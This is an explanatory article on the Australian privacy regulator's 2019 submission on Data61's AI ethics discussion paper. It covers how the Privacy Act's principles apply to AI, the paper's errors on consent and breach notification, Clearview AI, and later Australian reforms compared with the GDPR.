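# Angelene Falk's OAIC submission on Australia's 2019 AI ethics discussion paper

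## The 2019 consultation and the privacy regulator's part in it

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is the regulator that administers Australia's federal Privacy Act. In June 2019, under Angelene Falk, it made a written submission on a government discussion paper that proposed ethics principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The office mainly argued that an AI ethics framework should be "anchored in a fulsome explanation of how Australia's privacy regulations apply" (OAIC, 2019). It added that organisations should be accountable for how they handle personal information, and that the government should consider whether the law needed new protections.

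### The discussion paper

The proposal came from Data61, the data and digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO). *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019) set out eight "core principles for AI" and a kit of tools for applying them. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science paid for the study and ran the consultation on it. A steering committee from industry, government and community organisations guided the research, which drew on workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. The paper covered only civilian uses and defined AI broadly enough to include fairly simple automated decision systems as well as neural networks.

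CSIRO (2019) announced the paper on 5 April 2019 and said that feedback would inform the government's approach to AI ethics. Karen Andrews, the minister for industry, science and technology, said in *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence* that the government would use the paper and the responses to develop a national framework, with principles and practical measures that organisations and individuals could use "as a guide". She linked the work to the 2018–19 Budget, which had provided more than $29.9 million to grow the AI sector and support responsible development.

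Written submissions closed on 31 May 2019. Both the discussion paper and the minister's release give that date, although Technology Decisions' *Ethical AI guidelines under construction* (2019), a trade press report from launch day, gives 17 May.

The department asked respondents seven questions. It asked whether the principles were the right ones and whether anything was missing, whether they reflected the values of the Australian public, and whether an organisation that built a system on them would meet the needs of its customers and suppliers. It also asked whether the proposed tools would let an organisation put the principles into practice, and what else the organisation would need. The last two questions sought best-practice models from related fields and any ethical issues missing from the paper. None of the questions covered how the principles should fit with existing law. The OAIC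 organised its response under its own headings, not the department's questions, and gave most of the space to that subject.

The eight draft principles were as follows:

1. **Generates net benefits.** The benefits to people must be greater than the costs.
2. **Do no harm.** Developers must not design civilian systems to harm or deceive people, and should keep negative outcomes to a minimum.
3. **Regulatory and legal compliance.** The system must comply with all relevant "obligations, regulations and laws", from local to international.
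4. **Privacy protection.** Any system must ensure that "people's private data is protected and kept confidential", and must prevent data breaches that could cause harm.
5. **Fairness.** The system must not result in unfair discrimination, which calls for particular attention to bias in the training data.
6. **Transparency and explainability.** People must know when an algorithm that affects them is in use, and what information it relies on.
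7. **Contestability.** A person whom an algorithm affects must have an efficient way to challenge its use or its output.
8. **Accountability.** The people and organisations behind an algorithm should be identifiable and should answer for its effects, including unintended ones.

The accompanying toolkit had nine items: impact assessments, internal or external review, risk assessments, best practice guidelines, industry standards (potentially with certification), collaboration between industry and academia, regular monitoring, avenues of appeal, and consultation.

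Dawson and colleagues described the principles as "intended as a guide only", said that they were not offering legal guidance, and accepted that an ethical framework could not by itself ensure safe AI. They did think the principles could become groundwork for more specific codes or laws. The third and fourth principles fit a little awkwardly in a voluntary guide. The third makes obeying the law one of eight principles that nobody has to follow, and the fourth covers privacy, which the Privacy Act already governed, in words that differ from the Act's. Dawson and colleagues introduced the Act in a few short paragraphs and returned to it in a chapter on data governance. The OAIC thought that they had not always described it accurately.

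### The regulator and its commissioner

Parliament created the OAIC under the Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010 as an independent agency within the Attorney-General's portfolio. The OAIC's 2018–19 annual report described three areas of work: the proper handling of personal information, the public's right of access to government documents, and information management across the federal government. The office also routinely commented on other bodies' proposals, and that year it drafted submissions on digital platforms, automated vehicle data, the national electronic health record and several other subjects. It took part in the AI consultation as an ordinary respondent, and the department was free to disregard its advice.

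Falk had held senior positions in the office since 2012 and was deputy commissioner from 2016. She became acting Australian Information Commissioner and acting Privacy Commissioner on 24 March 2018, and the Governor-General appointed her to both posts on 16 August 2018. As Information Commissioner she headed the agency, and she was ten months into her first full term at the time of the submission. The OAIC's *Commissioner Falk reappointed* (2021) announced a three-year second term. Different people later held the two posts. Carly Kind started as Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024, according to the OAIC's *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner* (2024). Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus's *Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner* gave 15 August 2024 as the last day of Falk's term as Information Commissioner.

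The version of the submission on the OAIC's website is dated 24 June 2019, a little over three weeks after the consultation closed. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a joint response with the Australian National University, was also late and went in on 7 June. It is hard to say how much of the OAIC's submission Falk wrote herself. The web text is unsigned and uses "the OAIC" or "we" almost throughout. It uses a commissioner's first person only once, in the phrase "My office", when introducing a list of guidelines.

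Other evidence suggests that OAIC staff drafted the submission. The office had a Regulation and Strategy branch that drafted submissions on proposed legislation and advised on proposals that might affect privacy. At least one sentence in the submission, about the European Commission's expert group on AI, also appears word for word in the OAIC's *Artificial Intelligence governance and leadership white paper submission*, which went to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The office also cited its own earlier submission to the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms for two of its recommendations, third-party certification and a further look at the law. Falk was accountable for the agency's advice, so it seems fair to treat these as the OAIC's positions under her leadership, but they are not evidence of her private opinions.

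### The Privacy Act and the Australian Privacy Principles

The Privacy Act 1988 regulates the handling of personal information, which means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. The information need not be true or secret. A name, a photograph of a face and a bank record all qualify.

At the centre of the Act are 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which roughly follow the life of a piece of information:

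| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Running the organisation | APP 1 (open and transparent management), APP 2 (anonymity and pseudonymity) |
| Collecting | APP 3 (solicited information), APP 4 (unsolicited information), APP 5 (notice of collection) |
| Using and passing on | APP 6 (use or disclosure), APP 7 (direct marketing), APP 8 (disclosure across borders), APP 9 (government identifiers) |
| Keeping | APP 10 (quality), APP 11 (security) |
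| Answering to the individual | APP 12 (access), APP 13 (correction) |

The Australian Privacy Principles are legally binding under a section of the Privacy Act that the Federal Register of Legislation lists as "APP entities must comply with Australian Privacy Principles". They are principles only in the sense that Parliament wrote them in general terms. Several require "reasonable steps" and leave each organisation to work out what is reasonable in its own case. The OAIC regarded this generality as a strength because the same text can apply to a paper file and to a machine learning system. Where more detail is needed, the Commissioner can issue guidelines or register an enforceable code.

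An "APP entity" is a body that must comply with the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which includes most federal government agencies and many private organisations. The largest group outside the Act is small business, which generally means a business with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. Some small businesses are still covered. A case study in the OAIC's *Our annual performance statement* for 2018–19 describes a small business owner who rang for advice after a staff member stole clients' credit card details and spent more than $10,000. The business had to follow the APPs because it provided private health services. A small software firm could therefore build an AI tool without coming under the Act, unless an exception applied, such as the one for businesses that trade in personal information. The version of the Act that the Federal Register of Legislation (2018) published six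 months before the submission also had a separate exemption for political acts and practices.

A breach of an APP counts as an "interference with privacy", and in 2019 the Commissioner could respond in several ways. Most cases began with a complaint. The OAIC received 3,306 privacy complaints in 2018–19 and closed 2,920, in an average of 4.4 months. An early resolution team dealt with nearly two-thirds of them. Typical outcomes were an amended record, access to a file, an apology or some compensation. The Commissioner could also investigate without a complaint, and opened preliminary inquiries or investigations into 15 matters that year. An organisation under investigation could offer an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise to fix the problem, and two did.

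The next step was a determination, a formal ruling that the Commissioner had to make personally. Falk made three in 2018–19 and dismissed the complaint in one of them. A determination could declare that an organisation must apologise, pay compensation or change its practices. If the organisation refused, the complainant or the Commissioner had to ask a court to enforce the ruling, according to Global Compliance News' *Administrative Remedies*.

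Fines also required a court. For a serious or repeated interference with privacy, the Commissioner could apply for a civil penalty of up to $420,000 against an individual or $2.1 million against an organisation, according to Finlaysons' *Proposal for Increased Protection and Monetary Penalties under Privacy Act* (2019). The office had not used this power when it wrote its submission, and brought its first such case, against Facebook, in March 2020. In *Tougher penalties to keep Australians safe online*, a joint announcement of March 2019, the communications minister, Mitch Fifield, and the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, said that existing protections and penalties "fall short of community expectations". They planned to raise the penalties but had not done so by June. The law that the OAIC wanted to base AI ethics on was therefore binding, but its maximum penalty was small for a large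 company.

### A voluntary principle and a legal duty

Four days after the date on the submission, Falk decided a case that shows what "binding" meant in practice, though it did not involve AI. A customer complained that the Commonwealth Bank had used and disclosed personal information that was inaccurate, out of date or incomplete. Banking Day's *Privacy breach compels CBA audit* reported that records had stayed active for more than ten years after the bank sold the debt. Falk found a breach of APP 10.2, which covers the quality of information that an organisation uses or discloses. She directed the bank to apologise in writing within 60 days, to pay the customer $15,000 for non-economic loss, and to change its policies and procedures within 90 days.

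Suppose instead that a lender had used the same stale records in an automated credit assessment, and that only the draft ethics principles applied. The customer could have cited the principle on fairness, which covered the quality of training data, or the one on contestability. The lender might well have corrected the problem out of conscience or concern for its reputation. But if it had refused, the customer could not have appealed, because the discussion paper recommended avenues of appeal without giving any body the power to provide one. Nor could a regulator have found a breach, because the principles were guidance and imposed no legal obligations.

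A voluntary principle could still be useful. The third draft principle, on compliance with the law, added nothing to an APP entity's existing obligations, but the fourth, on privacy, was addressed to everyone who builds or uses AI. That included small businesses outside the Privacy Act, for which it set an expectation that the Act did not. It could also have prompted developers to think about privacy before anyone complained, whereas a determination usually comes after a complaint.

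The OAIC welcomed the discussion paper as timely and did not object to having a framework, but it was concerned about organisations bound by the Act. A business that read the draft privacy principle as a summary of its legal duties could have secured its computers, kept its data confidential and still breached the APPs, for instance by collecting more personal information than it reasonably needed.

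## What privacy law asks of AI, and what the discussion paper got wrong

Most of the OAIC's corrections concerned the discussion paper's chapter 3, on data governance, and its fourth draft principle, on privacy. The office worded them mildly, as suggestions for "future reports". Other privacy specialists were blunter. Anna Johnston, director of the consultancy Salinger Privacy and a former deputy privacy commissioner of New South Wales, wrote a joint submission with Nicole Stephensen and Nicole Hunt. Eleven colleagues also signed it, including Malcolm Crompton, a former federal Privacy Commissioner. They called chapter 3's account of privacy "so under-developed and inaccurate as to be misleading" (Salinger Privacy 2019).

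Dawson and colleagues said they were not giving legal guidance, and a paper on ethics can't be expected to cover privacy law in full. But they also made legal compliance one of their principles and included a table for rating legal risk. A developer without a lawyer could easily have relied on both.

### Personal information and sensitive information

Dawson and colleagues quoted the Privacy Act's definition of personal information correctly in chapters 2 and 3. Chapter 2 used the Act's term, but chapter 3 attached the definition to "personal data", and the fourth draft principle referred to "people's private data". The OAIC asked for "personal information" throughout, because the APPs apply only to information that meets the definition.

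The discussion paper's use of "personal data" is a minor slip. The term is usual in European law, and the Australian government has since used it in the title of a draft law, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), though the bill's clauses still use "personal information". Johnston and her co-authors overstated the problem when they wrote that the discussion paper wrongly defined what the Act covers, since only the wording was wrong.

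The term "private data" could be more misleading, because it suggests that privacy law covers only secret information. For example, a developer might collect public profile pictures from a social media site to train an image model. Few people would call the pictures private, but the people in them are identifiable, so a developer that is an APP entity must follow the APPs.

More seriously, the discussion paper omitted the category of sensitive information, which includes health and genetic information, biometric templates, and information about matters such as a person's racial origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. An organisation generally needs consent to collect it. Dawson and colleagues came close in their risk table, where they gave health data as an example of "sensitive" data, but in chapter 3 they wrote of "the sensitive nature of personal data" in general. Readers would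 not have learned that collecting face scans brings stricter duties than collecting addresses for a mailing list.

The OAIC discussed a case almost the same as the profile pictures in its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*, dated 21 October 2024. If the pictures are clear enough for someone to recognise the people and infer their race or a medical condition, the developer needs their consent or an exception in the Act. Without either, the developer must delete the pictures from the dataset. The OAIC also treats a model's false statement about an identifiable person as personal information.

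### When an organisation must report a data breach

Since 22 February 2018, organisations covered by the Act have had to report certain data breaches. As Dawson and colleagues described the scheme, an organisation must notify everyone affected by any unauthorised access or disclosure "that may cause harm". The OAIC replied with the actual test, which has three conditions:

1. Someone has accessed or disclosed personal information without authority, or the organisation has lost it.
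2. This is likely to result in serious harm to one or more people.
3. The organisation has not been able to prevent the likely risk of serious harm through remedial action.

If all three conditions are met, the organisation must notify the Commissioner and the people at risk. The OAIC's *Part 4 Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) scheme* defines "likely" as more probable than not. The harm must be serious, and it can be physical, psychological, emotional, financial or reputational.

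Suppose an employee emails a list of 500 customers' names and phone numbers to the wrong supplier, who deletes it at once. Mistakes like this are common. *Case study email errors*, by Victoria's information regulator, OVIC, describes a large government organisation that reported 78 privacy incidents in 2024–25. In 32 of them, staff sent an email to the wrong address or recipient.

Under the discussion paper's wording, the company would probably have to write to all 500 customers, because the disclosure was unauthorised and some harm was possible. The Act probably would not require this. The email meets the first condition, as the OAIC's *Part 1 Data breaches and the Australian Privacy Act* gives an email to the wrong person as an example of a data breach. But it probably does not meet the second, since names and phone numbers seldom lead to serious harm by themselves. Even if the list held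 something more damaging, its prompt deletion could remove the need to notify.

In a harder example from the OAIC's guide to the scheme, a claims manager sends the wrong client a file on 200 workers, including health information about their injuries, and one of the client's employees opens it. The client confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy, and the employee undertakes not to reveal the contents. The OAIC says the claims manager does not have to notify anyone.

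That result depends on a reply the organisation can trust. Meridian Lawyers' *Accidentally sending an email to the wrong email address can cost you* (2020) describes a clinic that said it had asked an unintended recipient to delete its emails and heard nothing back. It later asked Google whether anyone had opened them. The mistake happened in January 2018, just before the scheme began, but an organisation in the same position today could hardly claim to have removed the risk. Under the *Privacy Act 1988*, remedial action must also come before any serious harm occurs.

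The government wanted notices to help people protect themselves after a breach, for instance by changing their passwords, as it explained in the *Privacy Amendment (Notifiable Data Breaches) Bill 2016 Explanatory Memorandum* (2016). The threshold is high because, as the OAIC warns in *Part 3 Responding to data breaches*, notices about trivial breaches can cause needless anxiety and may lead people to stop taking serious ones seriously. The discussion paper's wording was therefore too broad, but it was also too narrow because it left out lost information. A developer who lost an unencrypted drive of training data might have concluded that the scheme did not apply.

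The number of people affected also matters, which makes training data a greater concern than a misdirected email. When a breach involves a very large number of people, the OAIC suggests it may be prudent to assume that at least one is likely to suffer serious harm. An attacker may not need to steal the dataset, since some attacks cause a model to reproduce parts of its training data.

### Consent and its limits

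Dawson and colleagues wrote that, for anyone working with personal data, "protecting the consent process is fundamental to protecting privacy". They thought organisations should deal with consent when they collect the data. Their risk table gave the lowest legal risk rating to applications in familiar legal territory that had consent for their use of data, and the highest to those that used large quantities of private data without consent or clear legal precedent. A developer could reasonably have concluded that getting consent was the main step in making a project lawful.

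The OAIC, by contrast, said that an organisation needs consent to collect sensitive information, but not ordinary personal information. Consent is also only one of several grounds for using information it already holds for a new purpose. Even with consent, an organisation can still breach the Act by collecting information it does not need. For example, a weather app that asks for its users' contact lists is probably collecting too much, even if every user agrees.

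Consent also has to be valid. The person must have the capacity to give it, and it must be voluntary, informed, current and specific. Dawson and colleagues listed these conditions, but the OAIC thought that AI could make them hard to meet. Johnston and her co-authors explained that data scientists often start with a large dataset without knowing what they will find in it, so they cannot tell people in advance what they are agreeing to.

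Salinger Privacy's submission described consent as an "exception to the rule", the rule being the law's limits on collecting, using and disclosing personal information. The phrase fits the reuse of existing records well, because under APP 6 an organisation may use information only for the purpose for which it collected it, unless the person consents or another exception applies. It fits sensitive information less well, because there the Act starts by requiring consent and then makes exceptions. The 2026 draft Bill would similarly require consent, with exceptions, for collecting sensitive information and for trading in personal information, but not for collection in general.

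Johnston and her co-authors also thought the discussion paper had confused consent with notice. An online shop that tells customers it will give their addresses to a courier has given notice. It has not asked for consent, and does not need to, because it collected the addresses for delivery.

Johnston and her co-authors also disagreed with the paper about Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that used data from millions of Facebook profiles, many of them belonging to friends of people who had installed an app. Dawson and colleagues presented the case as a failure of consent or privacy protection, and said it may not be enough "to merely follow the letter of the law". Johnston and her co-authors objected that this implied Facebook had complied with the law, when the British and Canadian privacy regulators had already found that it had not. They saw the case as mainly about companies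 using and passing on information in ways people did not expect. That seems the better reading, since the friends had never dealt with the app and would not have seen a clearer consent screen.

### Security and accuracy

The framework seemed to the OAIC to treat computer security as the way to protect privacy. APP 11 covers encryption and network security, but it also covers physical security and controls over which staff can open a file. Those controls matter because an employee can email a customer list without having to get past a firewall.

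Dawson and colleagues considered some of this. They reported that human error caused a large share of the 242 data breaches that organisations notified between April and June 2018, and they recommended training and regular checks. They also cited the OAIC's advice on "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a project from the start. But the wording of the fourth draft principle, probably the part most readers would have used, included none of this.

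APP 11 also requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information once it no longer needs it for a purpose that the APPs permit. This makes it harder for a developer to keep old records in case a later model can use them. In the discussion paper, Dawson and colleagues said that Australian law had no specific provision for a right like the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask an organisation to delete their information. Johnston and her co-authors replied in their joint submission that Australian organisations already had to get rid of information they no longer needed, whether or not anyone asked. They were right about the duty but attributed it to APP 12, which covers access, instead of APP 11.

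The OAIC mostly added to the paper's discussion of accuracy rather than correcting it. Dawson and colleagues had warned that inaccurate data could lead to discrimination, which they treated as a matter of fairness. The OAIC pointed out that the law already covered part of the problem. APP 10 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate, up to date and complete, and that it is relevant to the purpose when they use or disclose it. APPs 12 and 13 let people see their information and have mistakes corrected. The OAIC suggested that a revised paper mention these duties and the practical difficulty of meeting them with AI.

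But accuracy is only part of fairness, and the ethics principle covered a kind of unfairness that the APPs did not. One of the discussion paper's examples was Amazon's same-day delivery service, which Amazon first offered in American neighbourhoods where it already had many customers. This largely excluded neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, and would have done so even if Amazon's customer records were completely accurate.

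### Training a model on customer records

The duties are easier to see together in a hypothetical example. An electricity retailer wants to train a language model on ten years of customer complaints so that it can draft replies to new ones. The records contain names, addresses, payment histories and staff notes. Some notes mention a customer's illness because the customer depends on medical equipment at home. The company is large enough for the Act to apply.

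In a similar example from the OAIC's 2024 guidance, a bank gives old customer queries to a developer to adapt a chatbot. The OAIC released this guidance and another AI guide on the same day, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia* described them as a shift from enforcement towards proactive guidance. The legal principles are the same as those the OAIC set out in 2019, but the 2024 guidance explains in much more detail how they apply to training data.

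Under APP 3, the company should have collected only what it reasonably needed to deal with each complaint. If it now buys a dataset or scrapes complaints from a public forum, that is a new collection, which must be necessary, lawful and fair. The OAIC expects a developer to decide what a model is for before choosing the data, and does not accept an undefined future product as a purpose. A model that drafts replies probably does not need names or account numbers, so the company should consider removing them. Removing them does not immediately take the project outside the Act, because the OAIC treats de-identifying records as a use of them, and the staff notes might still identify someone.

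The company must then check what it told its customers in the notices that APP 5 requires at or around the time of collection, and in its privacy policy under APP 1. If it never mentioned training AI, changing the policy now will generally not be enough. The OAIC gives the example of a social media company that has collected posts since 2010, updates its policy in 2024 and uses the whole archive to train a model that it will license to others. The Act would not permit this if the link with the original service was too weak and users would not have expected it. A vague reference to "research" would not help the electricity retailer, because the OAIC wants notices to mention AI training explicitly.

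APP 6 is probably the hardest part. The retailer collected the complaints to resolve them, so training a model is a secondary purpose. It can still train the model if the customers consent or another exception applies. The most relevant exception applies if customers would reasonably expect the new use and it is related to the original purpose, or directly related in the case of the notes about illness. The retailer has a fair argument that drafting better replies is related to handling complaints, but would have a much weaker one if it planned to sell the model. It is harder to argue that someone who complained ten years ago expected any of this. The OAIC thinks developers will often struggle to show that people expected such a use.

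The guidance is a little loose on doubtful cases. In one place it tells developers to seek consent "and/or" offer a chance to opt out, and in another to do both. In the bank example, telling current and former customers and letting them opt out seems to be enough. Yet it also warns developers not to treat a failure to object as consent. A cautious company would leave out the notes about illness unless the customer had clearly agreed.

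This complicates the joint submission's argument that consent would mostly be irrelevant to developing AI and that research exceptions were the most likely legal route for machine learning. The submission was right that consent is hard to get for a large dataset. But the OAIC's guidance relies mainly on whether people would reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and consent becomes important again when a developer cannot show that they would. The discussion paper was wrong about the general rule but closer to correct about this particular use.

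APP 10 also requires the company to take reasonable steps to ensure the quality of personal information. If staff recorded a wrong balance or attached a complaint to the wrong account, the model might learn the error. The company should check the records, test the drafts and have a way to update the system. How much it must do depends on the stakes. The OAIC contrasts a song generator, which poses less privacy risk, with a tool that summarises insurance claims for claims assessors.

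The training set is also a second copy of ten years of customer information. Under APP 11, the company has to control who can open the copy, protect both the model and the database from attack, and destroy or de-identify the copy when it is no longer needed.

Access and correction are less settled. Correcting a mistake in a customer database is simple, but correcting a model already trained on it may not be. The OAIC advises developers to track where their data came from and to design systems with access, correction and withdrawn consent in mind. However, it places the access and correction principles (APPs 12 and 13) outside the scope of its guidance and does not explain what a company must do to a trained model. Dawson and colleagues had already written in 2019 that a right to be forgotten might be difficult to enforce once a developer had trained a model on the data.

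## Why the OAIC wanted ethics tied to enforceable duties

The OAIC corrected the discussion paper's account of privacy law because it wanted the ethics framework to build on that law. The OAIC spread its argument over several parts of the submission, but it comes down to five steps:

1. AI tools often rely heavily on personal information and may amplify existing risks to privacy.
2. The APPs already apply to AI, because they do not depend on any particular technology.
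3. People cannot manage these risks by themselves, so the organisations that handle their information must be accountable for it.
4. An AI ethics framework should therefore start from an accurate account of privacy law.
5. Where the law has gaps, the government should review it and consider adopting rights that exist elsewhere.

The OAIC wanted, in effect, ethics alongside enforceable law. When it wrote about "anchoring" the framework, it explicitly asked only for a full explanation of how privacy regulations apply, which the government could have provided by rewriting a chapter. But an explanation would achieve little if the duties were not binding, and much of the submission is about those duties. The OAIC wanted to use the Privacy Act, and improve it if necessary, and did not ask for a separate AI statute.

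### Why individual choice was not enough

Part of the Privacy Act relies on what the OAIC called "privacy self-management", in which organisations publish privacy policies and give people notices, and people use them to decide what to share. The Act also places duties directly on organisations, which the OAIC called organisational accountability. These duties apply even if nobody reads the policy. The broadest basis for this accountability is Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 1.2, which requires organisations to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that will ensure they comply with the APPs.

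Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat through a website that scores applicants. She can read the privacy policy, but she cannot see how the software weighs her information or whether it has confused her with someone else. If she objects to the scoring, she may lose the flat. The company can test the software, check its records and choose to collect less information, so it makes sense to put most of the burden on the company.

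The OAIC wanted to keep privacy self-management, in which people make their own choices about how their personal information is used. It thought those choices could be meaningful only if organisations were open about what they did, so it treated accountability as a support for choice. This was a cautious position, because openness does not in itself give people more options. If a rental website scored applicants and explained its scoring perfectly, a woman applying for a flat would still have to accept the scoring or look for another flat.

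### Tools for holding organisations to account

The OAIC named several tools that could make the general duties in the APPs more specific or show whether an organisation was meeting them.

A registered Australian Privacy Principle (APP) code has the most legal force. It sets out how the organisations it covers must comply with one or more APPs, and it can add requirements. Breaching a registered code is an interference with privacy, just as breaching an APP is. The OAIC cited the Commissioner's power to register codes as evidence that the law could adapt to AI, but did not propose an AI code. The 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act provided for an APP code, the Children's Online Privacy Code, which was due by December 2026 according to ACC, an association of corporate lawyers.

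A privacy impact assessment is a study of how a project might affect people's privacy, with recommendations for reducing or removing those effects. It is most useful early, when a team can still change what it builds or buys. Under a code that took effect in 2018, federal agencies must carry one out for every "high privacy risk" project, and the OAIC thought federal AI projects that relied on personal information were likely to qualify. If the tax office planned a model to choose whose returns to audit, it would probably need an assessment. A bank that built a similar model to detect fraud would not, because the code covers only agencies. The OAIC suggested that other organisations "may also want to consider" one.

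These assessments are one element of privacy by design, which also covers planning, staff training and project objectives. The OAIC connected privacy by design to APP 1.2, which requires organisations to take reasonable steps to comply with the privacy principles. An organisation that never considered privacy while building a system would struggle to show that it had taken such steps, but the Act did not expressly require it to design for privacy.

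The OAIC also supported third-party audit or certification, which Dawson and colleagues had included in their toolkit. An independent auditor with the right technical expertise would examine how an organisation handled personal information, and customers could rely on the result instead of trying to understand the model themselves. This would move some of the work from individuals to the organisations seeking a certificate.

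The drawback of certification is that organisations would choose whether to apply, and a company with poor practices would have little reason to do so. A certificate might also cover less than customers assumed. In a separate submission to Standards Australia, the national standards body, the OAIC warned that complying with a standard does not by itself mean an organisation has met its security duties under Australian Privacy Principle 11.

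### The OAIC's other AI submissions in 2019

The OAIC made two other submissions on AI that year and took largely the same position in both. The first, dated 19 June, responded to a white paper by the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum. The white paper raised the idea of a Responsible Innovation Organisation, a new body that might have powers to compel businesses as well as advise them.

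The OAIC (2019) said the existing framework could, "with appropriate adjustments", increase accountability and ensure effective oversight. It thought AI heightened privacy problems that other technologies also caused, which helps to explain why it did not want a separate regime. It noted that it could already audit organisations, investigate complaints and make codes. A second regulator with similar powers could duplicate its work and leave businesses and the public unsure which rules applied. The OAIC was more open to a centre of expertise like Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which supported regulators but did not regulate.

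The OAIC had an interest in not sharing its powers, so this advice deserves some caution. But duplication was a real risk. A company using AI to sort job applications might have received two sets of instructions about personal information, one from the OAIC and one from the new body.

The OAIC made its submission to Standards Australia later, after the competition regulator had published the final report of its digital platforms inquiry. It said that the existing privacy framework should "form the foundation of AI standards", which is clearer than the June request for a "fulsome explanation". It also strengthened its advice on impact assessments, saying that organisations "should" consider them.

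The biggest difference was in how the OAIC treated automated decisions. It told Standards Australia that an organisation should be able to explain what personal information and other factors an AI tool considered, how much weight the tool gave them and how it reached the decision. The OAIC added that organisations are more accountable if people can contest decisions that harm them. It had mentioned European rights on automated decisions in its June submission on the ethics framework, but had not discussed how anyone would challenge such a decision.

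The OAIC also dealt with new information that AI tools infer about people, which the Act treats as collected "by creation". Suppose a pharmacy's software infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The pharmacy has then collected health information about her, and it must destroy or de-identify that information if it could not lawfully have collected it directly. This is good evidence that the APPs can apply to AI, because the duty covers information the customer did not provide and may not know exists.

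### Whether the existing law was strong enough

Dawson and colleagues agreed that ethics alone would not be enough, but they also reported fears of over-regulation. The OAIC's approach partly addresses those fears, because companies take on no new duties when the government accurately explains existing ones. But new codes and European-style rights would impose costs, which the OAIC did not estimate.

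Other respondents thought the existing law was too weak to rely on. ACCAN, which represents consumers of communications services, said that human rights, legislative and regulatory frameworks could not completely protect people by themselves, and it wanted compliance and enforcement procedures for the ethical use of AI. The two positions are partly compatible, because the OAIC also wanted enforcement and accepted that the law might need to change. But the OAIC could enforce only privacy duties. If the rental website used accurate, lawfully collected information to score applicants in a way most people would consider unfair, ACCAN's proposal might have given the woman a remedy that the Privacy Act did not.

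Roger Clarke, a consultant and long-standing board member of the Australian Privacy Foundation, was much more critical. Clarke (2019), in *Submission re AI Report*, said the discussion paper appeared to assume that self-regulation might be enough, which he called "at best quaint, and at worst disingenuous". He had compiled 50 principles from about 30 earlier documents, and found only 12 of them in the paper's core principles. His objection to self-regulation does not rely on this count, which depends on his own list.

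Clarke thought AI was dangerous enough to justify acting before anyone had proved harm, but he did not want detailed legislation because he thought people understood the problems too poorly to write specific protections into a statute. He favoured co-regulation, in which government and industry share responsibility for making and enforcing rules, and suggested that the Australian Law Reform Commission should probably examine the subject. His approach has something in common with the OAIC's position, since an APP code can work in much the same way. An industry can draft the code, and the Commissioner can register and enforce it.

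The more serious disagreement was over the quality of Australian data protection law, which Clarke described as "riddled with exemptions, exceptions, overrides and designed-in loopholes". The small business exemption supports his criticism, since exempt AI developers could lawfully ignore the duties in a framework based on the Privacy Act. The OAIC did not discuss the exemption in its submission on the ethics framework, although it offered its security guide as a useful model for bodies outside the Act. By early 2026 the government had agreed in principle to remove the exemption, according to ACC, but had not yet done so.

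### What happened with Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, soon provided a test of the OAIC's argument. It copied more than three billion images from public websites, turned the faces in them into biometric templates and let police search for a match by uploading a photograph. Several Australian police forces tried the service in 2019 and 2020.

In October 2021 Falk determined that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act, including by collecting sensitive information without consent. She ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to destroy those it already had. She reached this result without an AI statute, which supports the OAIC's claim that the APPs can deal with new technology. The Act helped by expressly listing biometric templates as sensitive information.

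Enforcing the order was harder. Clearview argued that Australian law did not apply to it and took the case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which upheld the central finding on consent in May 2023. Clearview dropped its challenge that August. A year later Carly Kind, by then Privacy Commissioner, announced that the OAIC would take no further action, noting that regulators in other countries had also investigated the company. The order still stood, but an Australian regulator has few practical ways to check a database in the United States. The OAIC seems to have had less trouble establishing that the law applied to a foreign company than making the company obey it.

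### The European rights

The OAIC wanted Australian rules to work with those of other countries because personal information crosses borders. It cited AI guidance from Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union, and principles that Australia had endorsed in May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. For possible changes to the law, it looked mainly to the GDPR. It did not recommend copying the regulation, only considering whether some of its rights and duties would suit Australia:

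| GDPR provision | What it does | Australian law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure (Article 17) | Lets people have their information deleted in certain circumstances | No general right, but organisations must destroy or de-identify information they no longer need |
| Notice of automated decisions (Articles 13 to 15) | Requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions and the logic involved | A duty to disclose some automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December |
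| Impact assessments (Article 35) | Makes an assessment compulsory before high-risk processing | Compulsory for federal agencies' high-risk projects, with no general duty on companies |
| Protection by design and by default (Article 25) | Requires organisations to build in privacy and to use only the information they need by default | No express equivalent, though APP 1.2 covers some of the same ground |

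Parliament has gone furthest on automated decisions. In a footnote, the OAIC had suggested that the government could make algorithms more transparent by strengthening APP 1, which covers privacy policies, and APP 5, which covers notices to individuals. The 2024 amendments added APPs 1.7 to 1.9, which cover decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. If a computer program uses personal information to make such a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) announced guidance on the change in September.

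Under these rules, the rental website would probably have to disclose that it uses software to assess applicants and what kinds of personal information the software uses. It would not have to tell the woman that software had rejected her application, explain what counted against her or have staff reconsider. Article 22 of the GDPR goes further by restricting decisions that a computer makes entirely by itself if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR permits such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

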